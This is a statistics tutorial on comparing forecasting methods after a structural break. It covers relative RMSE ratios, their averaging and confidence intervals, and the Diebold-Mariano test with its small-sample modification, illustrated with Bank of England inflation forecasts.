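# Comparing forecasts after a structural break: relative RMSE and the modified Diebold-Mariano test in small samples

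## Why a structural break leaves few forecasts to compare

Forecast evaluation is the part of statistics and econometrics that measures how close forecasts come to what later happens. Much of it consists of comparing two methods. For example, a central bank may want to know whether to rely on its established method of forecasting inflation or a new one its staff have built. The established method is called the benchmark, and the new one is called the challenger. The benchmark is often simple, such as a random walk, which uses the latest value as the forecast for every later period, or an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values.

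Comparing forecasts is routine when there are several decades of them from a stable economy. It is much harder after a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Forecasts from before the break may be a poor guide to accuracy after it, and there are only a few dozen later forecasts, sometimes fewer than fifteen.

### Errors and their typical size

A forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK consumer price inflation would be 3.40% in the last quarter of 2022. It came to 10.78%, an error of 7.38 percentage points. The horizon, h, is the number of periods between the forecast and its target, here four quarters. Errors usually shrink as the target comes closer, though not always smoothly. The Bank's later forecasts for that same quarter, which Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast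 errors*, set out in full, were 5.81, 10.19, 13.10 and finally 10.86. For this reason evaluators keep horizons apart and judge, for instance, all the four-quarter-ahead forecasts together. Nine of those, from the same source, look like this:

| Forecast made | Target quarter | Forecast (%) | Outturn (%) | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 2022 Q4 | 3.40 | 10.78 | 7.38 | 54.5 |
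| Feb 2022 | 2023 Q1 | 5.21 | 10.26 | 5.05 | 25.5 |
| May 2022 | 2023 Q2 | 6.65 | 8.34 | 1.69 | 2.9 |
| Aug 2022 | 2023 Q3 | 9.52 | 6.70 | −2.82 | 8.0 |
| Nov 2022 | 2023 Q4 | 5.20 | 4.21 | −0.99 | 1.0 |
| Feb 2023 | 2024 Q1 | 3.01 | 3.59 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| May 2023 | 2024 Q2 | 3.38 | 2.04 | −1.34 | 1.8 |
| Aug 2023 | 2024 Q3 | 2.78 | 2.03 | −0.75 | 0.6 |
| Nov 2023 | 2024 Q4 | 3.13 | 2.48 | −0.65 | 0.4 |

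The mean square error is the average of the last column, about 10.5. Its square root, the root mean square error or RMSE, is back in percentage points: 3.2. In general, for n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ,

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n].

RMSE squares the errors, so with only nine forecasts, two large misses can determine the result. The first two forecasts, both made before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, account for 84% of the sum of squares, and the RMSE of the other seven is only 1.5.

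### Forecasting with only the past

A forecast error is fair evidence of a model's predictive value only if the forecaster could have made the forecast at the time. A model with enough parameters will fit the past closely even if it has no predictive value. In out-of-sample evaluation, evaluators therefore estimate the model on data up to some date, forecast h periods ahead, record the error, and repeat the process one period later. In the survey *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) describes this as mimicking what a forecaster would have done in real time.

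The estimation window is the past data used to estimate a model. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish three kinds. With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the model once, at the start, and keeps those parameters throughout. With a rolling window, the forecaster re-estimates the model every period on the same number of recent observations, dropping the oldest as a new one arrives. An expanding window, which they call recursive, grows by one observation each period and drops none. After a break, an expanding window keeps all the pre-break data and a rolling window drops them only gradually. Discarding them at once is difficult because, as Boot and Pick (2017) point out in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error*, both the break date and the new parameters are often known only imprecisely.

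The forecaster cannot test the model on the observations in the first estimation window. Clark and McCracken explain that using more data for estimation gives better parameters and probably better forecasts, but leaves less information about how accurate those forecasts are. They also note that the literature offers little guidance on where to split the sample. The trade-off matters little in a long series. Stata's *Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing*, a worked example on US inflation, uses the first 218 quarters after 1948 for estimation and still has 55 forecasts to evaluate. After a break, the estimation and evaluation samples must both come from a short stretch of data.

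### What a break does to the old record

*Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010) defines structural change as an irregular and permanent change in a parameter of interest. The parameter might be the mean of a series, its persistence (how strongly today's value depends on yesterday's), or the strength of the link between two variables, such as unemployment and inflation.

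Inflation after 2021 is a recent example. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the RMSE of its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 in 2022–25. A user who in 2021 expected errors of about 0.6 points would have underestimated their typical size by a factor of about six. In *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2023) examine why professional forecasters, including their colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, also repeatedly underpredicted the rise.

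It is debatable whether this episode was a break in the strict sense. The Bank's staff trace about half of the largest error in their August 2021 forecast to energy prices, and most of the rest to other global factors, which looks more like a run of very large shocks than a new regime. But inflation and wage growth kept exceeding the Bank's two- and three-year forecasts after the energy shock had passed, and the staff think there may have been a longer-lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and wages. Forecasters at the time had to choose a method without being able to tell whether they faced large shocks or a new regime.

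Comparing forecasts with a benchmark removes part of the problem, because a gas price spike affects both methods. The benchmark forecasts also got worse after 2020, and Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the large recent errors. But a break can still change which method is more accurate, as it does in a simulation in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026). The challenger there is a correction to a simple average of forecasts, and its advantage comes from persistence. Halfway through each simulated sample, the persistence coefficients fall from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1. Over 5,000 samples, the challenger's average mean square error is 27% below the benchmark's for the whole period but 11% above it for the forecasts after the break, so an analyst who used the full record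 would pick the method that is now less accurate.

Rossi shows that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. In one of her examples, a variable y depends on a predictor x with coefficient β, plus noise, and the forecaster ignores x and always forecasts zero. The expected squared error is then the variance of the noise plus β² times the variance of x. Suppose x has variance 1, β jumps from 0 to 1, and the noise variance falls from 2 to 1. The expected squared error is 2 both before and after the break. Rossi advises evaluating forecasting performance directly instead of testing for parameter breaks. For someone choosing a method today, that means looking at the forecasts made since the break.

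### Counting the forecasts that remain

Suppose 48 months have passed since a break and the forecaster sets aside the first 24 for estimation. The first one-month-ahead forecast, made at the end of month 24, has month 25 as its target. The last has month 48. That makes 24 forecasts. A twelve-month-ahead forecast made at the end of month 24 has month 36 as its target, so the usable targets run from month 36 to month 48, and there are only 13. Clark and McCracken's counting rule gives the same answer. With M periods since the break and R of them set aside for estimation,

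n = M − R − h + 1.

For M = 48 the rule gives:

| Months set aside for estimation | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 34 | 31 | 25 |
| 24 | 24 | 22 | 19 | 13 |
| 36 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

Even 13 overstates the effective sample size, because each forecast spans twelve months and consecutive forecasts share eleven of them. Only two of the thirteen spans, months 25 to 36 and months 37 to 48, do not overlap each other.

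Quarterly data are scarcer still. Three years after a break there are 12 observations, which allow at most 12 one-quarter-ahead forecasts to be evaluated. Evaluating all 12 requires a method that needs no post-break data for estimation, such as a random walk or a model estimated on pre-break data. Setting aside the first four quarters for estimation, a very small sample, leaves 8 forecasts one quarter ahead and 5 forecasts a year ahead.

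Published evaluations run into the same limits. Abiry and colleagues evaluate the Bank's inflation forecasts from 2015 to 2025 and lose no observations to estimation, yet they have only 43 for the current quarter and 31 at a horizon of twelve quarters. Their test of bias in the GDP forecasts leaves out the pandemic quarters, which reduces the counts to 35 and 22. The period that the Bank examines most closely starts with its August 2021 forecast. With four forecasts a year, its staff could judge five three-year-ahead forecasts from that period, the latest from August 2022, and nine two-year-ahead forecasts, the latest from August 2023. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, compares machine-learning models on 13 or 17 post-pandemic quarters, depending on the variable. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) compares forecasts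 during a break that was still under way, with seven monthly forecasts in each of four regions. By contrast, *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of machine-learning and Phillips-curve forecasts of inflation, has 204 to 208 observations and still treats that as modest enough to need a small-sample correction.

Waiting helps by adding one observation per period, but forecasters usually learn of a break late. Eklund and colleagues explain that standard tests for a break at an unknown date need some data from after the break, and typically assume that the last 5% to 15% of the sample contains no break. In a forty-year monthly series, that is the last two to six years, so the whole post-break sample of 48 months could fall within the period the test excludes.

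### Chance

Two methods almost never have the same RMSE, so one almost always looks better. In the Stata example, the challenger adds unemployment to an autoregression for the change in inflation. Its mean squared error over the 55 forecasts is 0.904, against 0.921 for the benchmark. The gap of 0.017 has a standard error of 0.051, which estimates how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. The gap is a third of its standard error, so it is no evidence that the challenger forecasts better.

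A statistical test makes this reasoning formal. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two methods are equally accurate on average, and rejects it if the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one would be too low were the null true. The conventional threshold is 5%. The test's usefulness depends on its size and power. Size is how often it rejects the null when the methods are equally accurate. If a test designed to do so in 5 comparisons out of 100 does so in 15, it finds a difference too often when there is none. Power is how often it rejects the null when one method is better. When power is low, the test misses most real improvements, so a failure to reject is very weak evidence that the methods are equally accurate.

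Having fewer forecasts makes the average gap noisier, which reduces the test's power. The noise is also harder to estimate, and if the estimate is too low, the test rejects too often. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past values, makes this worse. In the nine Bank of England errors above, the correlation between one error and the next is about 0.5. Forecasters in November 2021 and February 2022 missed the same energy shock, so their two large errors are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to two. A formula that treats the nine errors as independent will overstate how much evidence the sample contains.

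The Bank's staff write that statistical tests of their recent errors need longer samples to give meaningful results, and they use model simulations and narrative for the years since 2021. A forecaster who has to choose between two methods now can't always wait for a longer sample. The forecaster must then use the dozen or few dozen forecasts available to estimate how large the difference in accuracy is and to judge whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

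## The relative RMSE ratio

The usual estimate of how far two methods differ in accuracy is a ratio. The evaluator computes both RMSEs over the same n periods and divides the challenger's by the benchmark's:

relative RMSE = RMSE_c / RMSE_b = √(Σ e²_c,t / Σ e²_b,t).

A ratio below 1 means the challenger has the lower RMSE. For example, a crude benchmark for the nine Bank of England forecasts above is to predict that inflation will always equal the Bank's 2% target. Over those nine quarters, the benchmark's RMSE is 4.89 percentage points and the Bank's is 3.25, so the relative RMSE is 0.66.

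Many papers report the MSE ratio, which is the square of the relative RMSE, or the percentage reduction in MSE, which is 100 × (1 − MSE ratio). A relative RMSE of 0.90 means a 10% reduction in RMSE and, because 0.90² = 0.81, a 19% reduction in MSE.

| Relative RMSE | MSE ratio | Change in MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −10% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | −19% |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | −36% |
| 0.66 | 0.44 | −56% |
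| 1.10 | 1.21 | +21% |

For small gains, the percentage reduction in MSE is about twice the reduction in RMSE, so a reader who mistakes an MSE ratio of 0.90 for an RMSE ratio will overestimate the improvement in RMSE by a factor of about two. Stock and Watson (2002), for example, report MSE ratios in *Macroeconomic forecasting using diffusion indexes*. Sign conventions also differ. In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) subtract an average ratio from 1 to get a skill score, so positive values favour the challenger. *GraphCast* (2022), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, divides the difference in RMSE by the benchmark's RMSE, so negative scores favour the new model.

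### Units, difficulty and the choice of benchmark

Because a ratio has no units, it can be used, unlike raw RMSEs, to compare results for inflation with results for retail sales. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, report that five of the 1,001 series in a forecasting competition largely determined the RMSE rankings. In their own test, they ranked the same forecasting methods on five different subsamples of series. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.53 for a measure that divides each error by the random walk's error.

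The ratio also allows for how hard the period was to forecast, since a shock that raises both RMSEs in proportion leaves it unchanged.

When the benchmark is a random walk, economists call the relative RMSE Theil's U, or U2. It was never popular outside economics. Armstrong and Collopy cite a survey of 145 forecasting experts in which only 2% preferred it.

The relative RMSE ratio depends on the benchmark as much as on the challenger. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that large benchmark errors make a model's own errors look small, and that a very good benchmark makes them look large. The Bank's forecasts show both effects. The ratio of 0.66 is low largely because 2% was a terrible forecast for 2022 and 2023. In the last three quarters of the sample, inflation was back near the target, so the benchmark's errors were almost zero. The ratio for those quarters is 3.5, although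 the Bank's RMSE had fallen to less than one percentage point.

After a break, a falling ratio may mean only that the benchmark has got worse. Suppose the challenger's RMSE rises from 0.6 to 1.8 and the benchmark's from 0.6 to 2.0. The ratio improves from 1.00 to 0.90 even though the challenger's typical error triples, so a ratio should be reported with the RMSE of at least one method. Armstrong and Collopy also point out that a relative measure scores cutting an error from 40 to 20 the same as cutting it from 10 to 5, although the first cut is usually worth more to whoever uses the forecast.

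No benchmark is hard to beat in every setting. For US inflation, *Forecasting in the Fog* finds that the random walk does at least as well as seven more elaborate models at short and medium horizons. For output growth, a no-change forecast is easy to beat, as the survey forecasts at the end of this section show. Ratios are easy to convert from one benchmark to another, since the ratio of A to C is the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, provided all three methods cover the same periods.

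### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, object to two ways of using a benchmark. Dividing each error by the benchmark's error in the same period gives a ratio with an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the benchmark's error is sometimes almost zero. Dividing the average size of the forecast's errors by that of the benchmark's, as the relative RMSE does, avoids this but requires several forecasts of the same series.

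Scaled errors are an alternative to the relative RMSE. The forecaster divides each error by the mean absolute error of a naive one-step forecast in the estimation sample, then averages the absolute values to get the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) divides each squared error by the naive forecast's in-sample mean squared error, then takes the square root of the average.

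These measures work with even one forecast per series, but they are poorly suited to comparing forecasts after a break. If the estimation sample ends before the break, the denominator reflects the old regime. A scaled error of 4 could then come from either a poor model or a calm decade before the break. The forecast horizon is another problem. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that forecasts made many steps ahead will look bad against a one-step denominator because the naive method had an easier task.

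For two methods on one series, the choice makes no difference to the comparison, because both RMSSEs have the same denominator. It cancels in their ratio, which leaves the relative RMSE.

### One bad period

In a short sample, one large error can reverse the ranking of two forecasts by relative RMSE. Suppose an analyst compares a challenger with a benchmark over 24 periods. In 23 of them, the challenger's squared error is 0.8 and the benchmark's is 1.0. In the remaining period, the squared errors are 9 for the challenger and 4 for the benchmark. The challenger's total is 27.4 and the benchmark's is 27, so the relative RMSE is √(27.4/27) = 1.007. Without that period it is √0.8 = 0.894. The challenger's squared error is lower by 0.2 in each of the 23 periods, 4.6 in total, but higher by 5 in the remaining one.

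The same bad period matters less as the sample grows:

| Number of forecasts | Ratio with the bad period | Ratio without it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.089 | 0.894 |
| 24 | 1.007 | 0.894 |
| 48 | 0.956 | 0.894 |
| 96 | 0.927 | 0.894 |

An outlier can also exaggerate the better method's advantage. *Statistically significant forecasting improvements* (Ashley, 2003) compares two models of the US wheat market, one using Kansas City prices and the other Chicago prices. Over the 16 quarters from 1996 to 1999, the Kansas City model forecast domestic consumption with a 19% lower MSE, a relative RMSE of 0.90, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. But both models made a very large error in the third quarter of 1996. When Ashley dropped that quarter, the MSE reduction shrank to 15% and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

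Ashley argues that no test of the MSEs is sensible with that quarter included, since such tests assume that the errors all come from the same distribution. This is a good reason to leave the quarter out of the test, but a weaker reason to ignore it altogether, because the error affected people who used the forecasts, and after a break they may care most about the large misses. The defensible course is to report the ratio with and without the quarter and to name the quarter, because in a sample this small an analyst who drops outliers only when they hurt the challenger can produce almost any ratio.

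### Averaging several ratios

Analysts often have a ratio for each of several series, horizons or countries and want one summary. The arithmetic mean is a poor choice because it favours whichever method is the benchmark. If the challenger halves the RMSE on one series (ratio 0.5) and doubles it on another (ratio 2), the mean is 1.25, so the challenger seems 25% worse. If the two methods swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the mean is still 1.25, so the other method now seems 25% worse. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) use these numbers in *Forecast Error Measures* to show this bias.

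The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and then exponentiates, gives √(0.5 × 2) = 1. It also has the advantage that the geometric mean of the MSE ratios is the square of the geometric mean of the RMSE ratios. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Here the arithmetic mean of the MSE ratios is 2.125, whose square root is 1.46, while the arithmetic mean of the RMSE ratios is 1.25.

Davydenko and Fildes weight each logarithm by the number of forecasts behind it. They do this for ratios of mean absolute errors, but the arithmetic carries over:

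average ratio = exp[(n₁ ln r₁ + … + n_m ln r_m) / (n₁ + … + n_m)].

The weights matter when some series have far more post-break data than others. If a quarterly series has 12 forecasts and a ratio of 0.8, and a monthly series has 36 forecasts and a ratio of 1.1, the unweighted geometric mean is 0.94 and the weighted one is 1.02. Weighting suits an analyst who wants the more precise ratio to count for more. If the two series are equally important to the decision, the unweighted mean is more appropriate, though less precise.

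Geometric means have become standard in benchmarks of machine-learning forecasters. Shchur and colleagues use one for their skill score, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) follows the same method. But a single ratio near zero can sharply lower a geometric mean, so Shchur and colleagues limit ratios to between 0.01 and 100.

The median ratio is unaffected by the size of extreme ratios, so it can hide large losses on individual series. If five series have ratios of 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 1.60 and 2.10, the median is 0.95, which looks like a modest and widespread gain. The geometric mean is 1.21 because the challenger is far worse on two of the series. The median would still be 0.95 if the last ratio were 1.05 or 5. Armstrong and Collopy found medians of little value for tuning a model because real changes in accuracy often left them unchanged. A median ratio is informative when reported with the geometric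 mean and the range, but misleading alone.

### An approximate confidence interval

A ratio from a dozen forecasts is a rough estimate, and a confidence interval gives an idea of how rough. The standard approach works with the logarithm of the ratio. Logarithms turn the ratio into a difference:

ln(relative RMSE) = ½ (ln MSE_c − ln MSE_b).

The delta method then replaces each logarithm by a straight line close to the estimated value. A small change in an MSE changes its logarithm by the change divided by the MSE, so the sampling error of the log ratio is roughly half the average of

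z_t = e²_c,t / MSE_c − e²_b,t / MSE_b,

with the population MSEs in the denominators. In practice the analyst uses the sample MSEs to compute z_t, and the standard error is

s.e. = ½ √(long-run variance of z_t) / √n.

The long-run variance is the variance of z_t plus twice the sum of its autocovariances. An approximate 95% interval for ln(ratio) runs from ln(ratio) − 1.96 s.e. to ln(ratio) + 1.96 s.e., and exponentiating both ends gives an interval for the ratio. This interval cannot include negative values, and swapping the two methods replaces its endpoints with their reciprocals. *Interval estimators for ratios of independent quantiles and interquantile ranges* (2018) uses the same log-and-exponentiate step for ratios of variances.

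For the nine Bank forecasts against the 2% benchmark, the variance of z_t is 0.67. If the nine values were independent, the standard error would be ½ √(0.67/9) = 0.136 and the interval would run from 0.51 to 0.87. Replacing 1.96 with 2.31, the Student's t value for eight degrees of freedom, gives a wider interval, from 0.48 to 0.91.

But four-quarter-ahead forecasts overlap, so the calculation should include the autocovariances at the first three lags. Adding them cuts the long-run variance from 0.67 to 0.07, mainly because z_t happens to be 1.94 for the first forecast and −1.41 for the third. The interval based on 1.96 then narrows to 0.61 to 0.72, which is implausibly narrow for nine overlapping forecasts. The formula is sound, but nine observations are too few for a usable estimate of the long-run variance.

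Longer samples can leave a lot of uncertainty too. Stock and Watson print a standard error beside each MSE ratio. One of their models forecasts US industrial production a year ahead from factors extracted from 215 monthly series. Over 336 overlapping monthly forecasts, its MSE is 0.57 times that of an autoregression, with a standard error of 0.27. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.04 to 1.10 for the MSE ratio. Calculating the interval in logs and converting it to an RMSE ratio gives 0.47 to 1.20, around an estimate of 0.75. Both intervals include 1, so the 43% reduction in MSE is compatible with no improvement.

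### When to use a bootstrap instead

A bootstrap uses resampling instead of the formula. The analyst draws n periods at random with replacement, keeping the two methods' errors for each period together, recomputes the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios form the interval. When errors are autocorrelated, the analyst has to draw blocks of consecutive periods to preserve the dependence.

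The bootstrap is preferable when squared errors are very skewed, since the delta method relies on a normal approximation, and when the summary is a statistic such as the median of several ratios, for which no simple formula exists. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) compares the two approaches on independent data. Delta-method intervals covered the true ratio far less often than they should have when the denominator's mean was close to zero, and in some designs they needed more than 100,000 observations to reach the intended coverage. The percentile bootstrap tended to do better in finite samples. The problem is milder for forecasters because a benchmark MSE is rarely near zero, but the MSE of a method that is nearly perfect for a few quarters, like the 2% forecast in late 2024, comes close.

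With very few forecasts the bootstrap also fails, because it can only resample the errors that occurred. In the outlier example, 36% of resamples of the 24 periods omit the bad period and give a ratio of exactly 0.894. Another 38% contain it once and give 1.007, and most of the rest contain it two or three times. The percentile interval is 0.89 to 1.15, against 0.84 to 1.21 from the delta method, and both depend almost entirely on that one period. Resampling in blocks makes the shortage of distinct errors worse, since twelve forecasts contain only three separate blocks of four. Ashley's remedy is to bootstrap the bootstrap, recomputing the significance level a hundred times and reporting the middle half of the results. For the wheat models without the outlying quarter, that range was 3% to 14%, so 15 forecasts left the significance level quite uncertain.

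The two methods also share a bias. If a forecasting method is usually accurate but occasionally makes very large errors, a short sample will often miss those errors, so the ratio tends to make the method look better than it is. Davydenko and Fildes consider this bias negligible in practice for mean absolute errors once a series has more than five forecasts. Squared errors are more skewed, so the relative RMSE probably needs more forecasts.

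### Ratios beside p-values

Published tables usually give a ratio and a p-value, but seldom an interval. A typical example uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Stark (2010) compared the survey's median forecasts of US output growth with three benchmarks, and Shin and Schor (2026) replicate his results in *ForeComp*, a software package for forecast comparison. One benchmark is a no-change forecast. The other two are an indirect autoregression, which steps forward one quarter at a time, and a direct autoregression, which forecasts the target quarter in one step. The table covers 90 forecasts per horizon from 1985 to 2007, evaluated against the first official release of the data. The p-values in brackets come from a Diebold-Mariano test of equal MSE.

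| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey RMSE | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Ratio to no-change | 0.681 (0.000) | 0.771 (0.001) | 0.782 (0.016) | 0.770 (0.025) | 0.736 (0.004) |
| Ratio to indirect autoregression | 0.806 (0.020) | 0.925 (0.443) | 0.986 (0.863) | 0.994 (0.911) | 0.981 (0.711) |
| Ratio to direct autoregression | 0.806 (0.020) | 0.933 (0.483) | 0.985 (0.861) | 0.993 (0.890) | 0.948 (0.287) |

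The survey is clearly more accurate than the no-change forecast at every horizon. It has a clear advantage over the autoregressions only in the current quarter, when forecasters already have some data on that quarter. At four quarters, the survey's RMSE ratio is 0.736 relative to no-change and 0.981 relative to the indirect autoregression. The autoregression's own ratio to no-change is therefore 0.75, so a simple model achieves nearly all of the survey's apparent gain.

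A lower ratio does not always have a lower p-value. Against the no-change forecast, the ratio of 0.782 at two quarters has a smaller p-value than the ratio of 0.770 at three. Against the autoregressions, a ratio of 0.925 has a p-value of 0.443, while a ratio of 0.948 has a p-value of 0.287. The p-value also depends on how much the gap in squared errors varies from period to period, so a small gap between methods with nearly the same errors can be significant when a larger gap between methods with quite different errors is not.

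The results also depend on the choice of outturn. If the evaluator uses the data published a quarter later, the current-quarter ratio to the autoregressions rises from 0.806 to 0.878 and its p-value rises from 0.020 to 0.070, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

A reader can compute a rough interval from such a table. Dividing the absolute value of ln(ratio) by the normal value that corresponds to the p-value gives an approximate standard error for ln(ratio). For a ratio of 0.925 with p = 0.443, the standard error is 0.078 / 0.767 = 0.10, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.76 to 1.13. One quarter ahead, the survey's RMSE could be anywhere from about 24% lower than the autoregression's to about 13% higher, and 90 forecasts are too few to show which is more accurate.

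## The Diebold-Mariano test and its small-sample modification

The p-values beside the survey's ratios come from the Diebold-Mariano (DM) test, now the usual way to judge whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, designed it for the forecast errors that occur in practice, which may be biased, non-normal, autocorrelated and correlated between the two methods.

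### From squared errors to a test statistic

The test uses the difference between the two methods' squared errors in each period, the loss differential:

d_t = e²_b,t − e²_c,t.

A positive d_t means that the challenger's forecast was closer to the actual value in period t. The mean d̄ is the benchmark's MSE minus the challenger's. For a relative RMSE of r, it equals MSE_b × (1 − r²), so it is positive exactly when r is below 1. The null hypothesis of equal accuracy is that d_t has an expected value of zero, so the two methods can be compared by testing the mean of a single series.

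Suppose an analyst has 24 forecasts from each method. The benchmark's MSE is 1.00 and the challenger's is 0.81, so the relative RMSE is 0.90 and d̄ is 0.19. The variance of d_t is 0.49, which makes its standard deviation 0.70, nearly four times the mean. If the 24 values are independent, the standard error of d̄ is √(0.49/24) = 0.143, and the statistic is

DM = 0.19 / 0.143 = 1.33.

In large samples DM has a standard normal distribution when the null is true, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects if |DM| > 1.96. Here the p-value is 0.18, so the 10% reduction in RMSE over 24 forecasts could easily be due to chance.

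Loss differentials are often autocorrelated, and the general formula replaces their variance with the long-run variance, ω²:

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/n), where ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + … + γ̂_{h−1}).

Here γ̂₀ is the variance of d_t and γ̂_k is its autocovariance at lag k, the average product of deviations from d̄ that are k periods apart:

γ̂_k = (1/n) Σ (d_t − d̄)(d_{t−k} − d̄), summing over t = k+1 to n.

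The autocovariances count twice because the variance of a sum includes every pair of periods in both orders. Positive autocovariances increase ω̂² and so shrink DM toward zero.

### Why the sum stops at h − 1

Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, derive the property of optimal forecasts that determines the number of autocovariances. An optimal forecast uses everything known when the forecaster makes it, so its error can come only from news that arrives afterwards. The error in a January forecast for April comes from the news of February, March and April. The error in a February forecast for May comes from the news of March, April and May, so the two errors share two months of news. The errors for April and June share only April's news, and the errors for April and July share none.

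Three-month-ahead errors are therefore correlated at lags of one and two months and uncorrelated beyond that. In general, h-step errors share news at lags up to h − 1. One-step errors share none, so ω̂² is just the variance.

In the example, suppose the forecasts are three months ahead and the autocovariances are 0.20 at lag one and 0.10 at lag two. Then

ω̂² = 0.49 + 2 × (0.20 + 0.10) = 1.09,

the standard error rises from 0.143 to 0.213, and DM falls to 0.89. The autocorrelations are only 0.41 and 0.20, yet they more than double the long-run variance. The 24 overlapping forecasts are about as informative on the mean as 11 independent ones.

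The h − 1 rule can overstate or understate how long the loss differential stays correlated. Diebold and Lopez note that the two methods may share their autocorrelation, in which case the errors are correlated but the loss differential is not. Correlation that lasts longer than h − 1 periods is more of a concern. Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, list several causes, including forecasts that are not optimal and comparisons with a naive benchmark. Both causes are likely after a break, since a model fitted to the old regime tends to repeat its mistakes. Alternating calm and volatile periods can also make squared errors correlated at longer lags, even if the errors are not.

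### The assumption of a stable loss differential

The test depends on one main assumption, which Diebold calls Assumption DM. The loss differential must have the same expected value in every period, its autocovariances must depend only on the lag, and its variance must be positive and finite. The errors of each method need not be stable, because a disturbance that affects both may cancel when the analyst subtracts one loss from the other.

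With squared errors it disappears only partly. Suppose a common shock adds u to both errors, so that the benchmark's error is u + a and the challenger's is u + b. Then

d_t = a² − b² + 2u(a − b).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the differential is 0.2 when u is zero and 2.2 when u is 5. An energy shock that affects both methods equally can thus make one period's differential eleven times as large.

The nine Bank of England forecasts show how unstable the loss differential d_t can be. Against the benchmark that always predicts 2%, its first four values average 29.2 and its last five average 0.7, so the overall mean of 13.4 describes neither group. Nine overlapping observations are too few to show whether the expected value fell.

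Diebold regards the assumption as an approximation that analysts can check. He recommends plotting the loss differential, examining its autocorrelations and testing it for trends and breaks. He adds that regime switches are compatible with the assumption if they recur in a stable pattern, as recessions might. A one-off break does not meet this condition. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu likewise describe the DM test as one for a stable environment.

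Testing only forecasts from after the break avoids the most obvious violation but does not guarantee stability, because a model re-estimated on a growing post-break sample should become more accurate over time. Diebold suggests that this drift may be small enough to ignore, which is plausible when the estimation sample grows from 200 observations to 250 but much less so when it grows from 12 to 48. With two dozen observations, a formal test for a break in d_t will miss all but the largest changes, so a plot of d_t is more useful.

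### The 1997 correction

The normal critical values are accurate only for large n. In small samples the original test tends to reject too often, partly because ω̂² is too low on average. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed the modified (MDM) test, which rescales the statistic and uses critical values from Student's t distribution.

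The rescaling follows from counting. Let V be the true variance of d̄, and V̂ = ω̂²/n its estimate. V̂ is a sum of products of deviations, divided by n². There are n products at lag zero and n − k at each later lag k, and the products at the later lags count twice. The total is

n + 2[(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + (n − h + 1)] = n(2h − 1) − h(h − 1).

If the analyst could measure deviations from the true mean, V̂ would equal V on average. But the true mean is unknown, and the sample mean fits the sample better than the true mean does, which makes each product too low by about V. The average value of V̂ is therefore

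E(V̂) ≈ V × [1 − (n(2h − 1) − h(h − 1))/n²] = V × [n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n.

For 24 forecasts at h = 3 there are 24 + 2 × (23 + 22) = 114 products. Dividing by 24² = 576 gives a bias of 20%. To remove it, the analyst divides V̂ by the fraction on the right. V̂ is under a square root in the denominator of DM, so this is the same as multiplying the statistic by the square root of the fraction:

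MDM = DM × √{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}.

The expression is simpler than it looks. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by n turns the top into (n − h)² + (n − h), so the correction factor is

√[(n − h)(n − h + 1)] / n,

or roughly 1 − h/n. It depends only on the number of forecasts and the horizon:

| n | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.306 | – |
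| 12 | 0.957 | 0.791 | 0.540 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.979 | 0.896 | 0.771 | 0.520 |
| 48 | 0.990 | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.760 |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 0.931 | 0.856 |

The factor is zero at h = n because deviations from a sample mean always add up to zero, which makes the variance plus twice the sum of all n − 1 autocovariances exactly zero whatever the data. The variance estimate then contains no information, and the factor removes the statistic.

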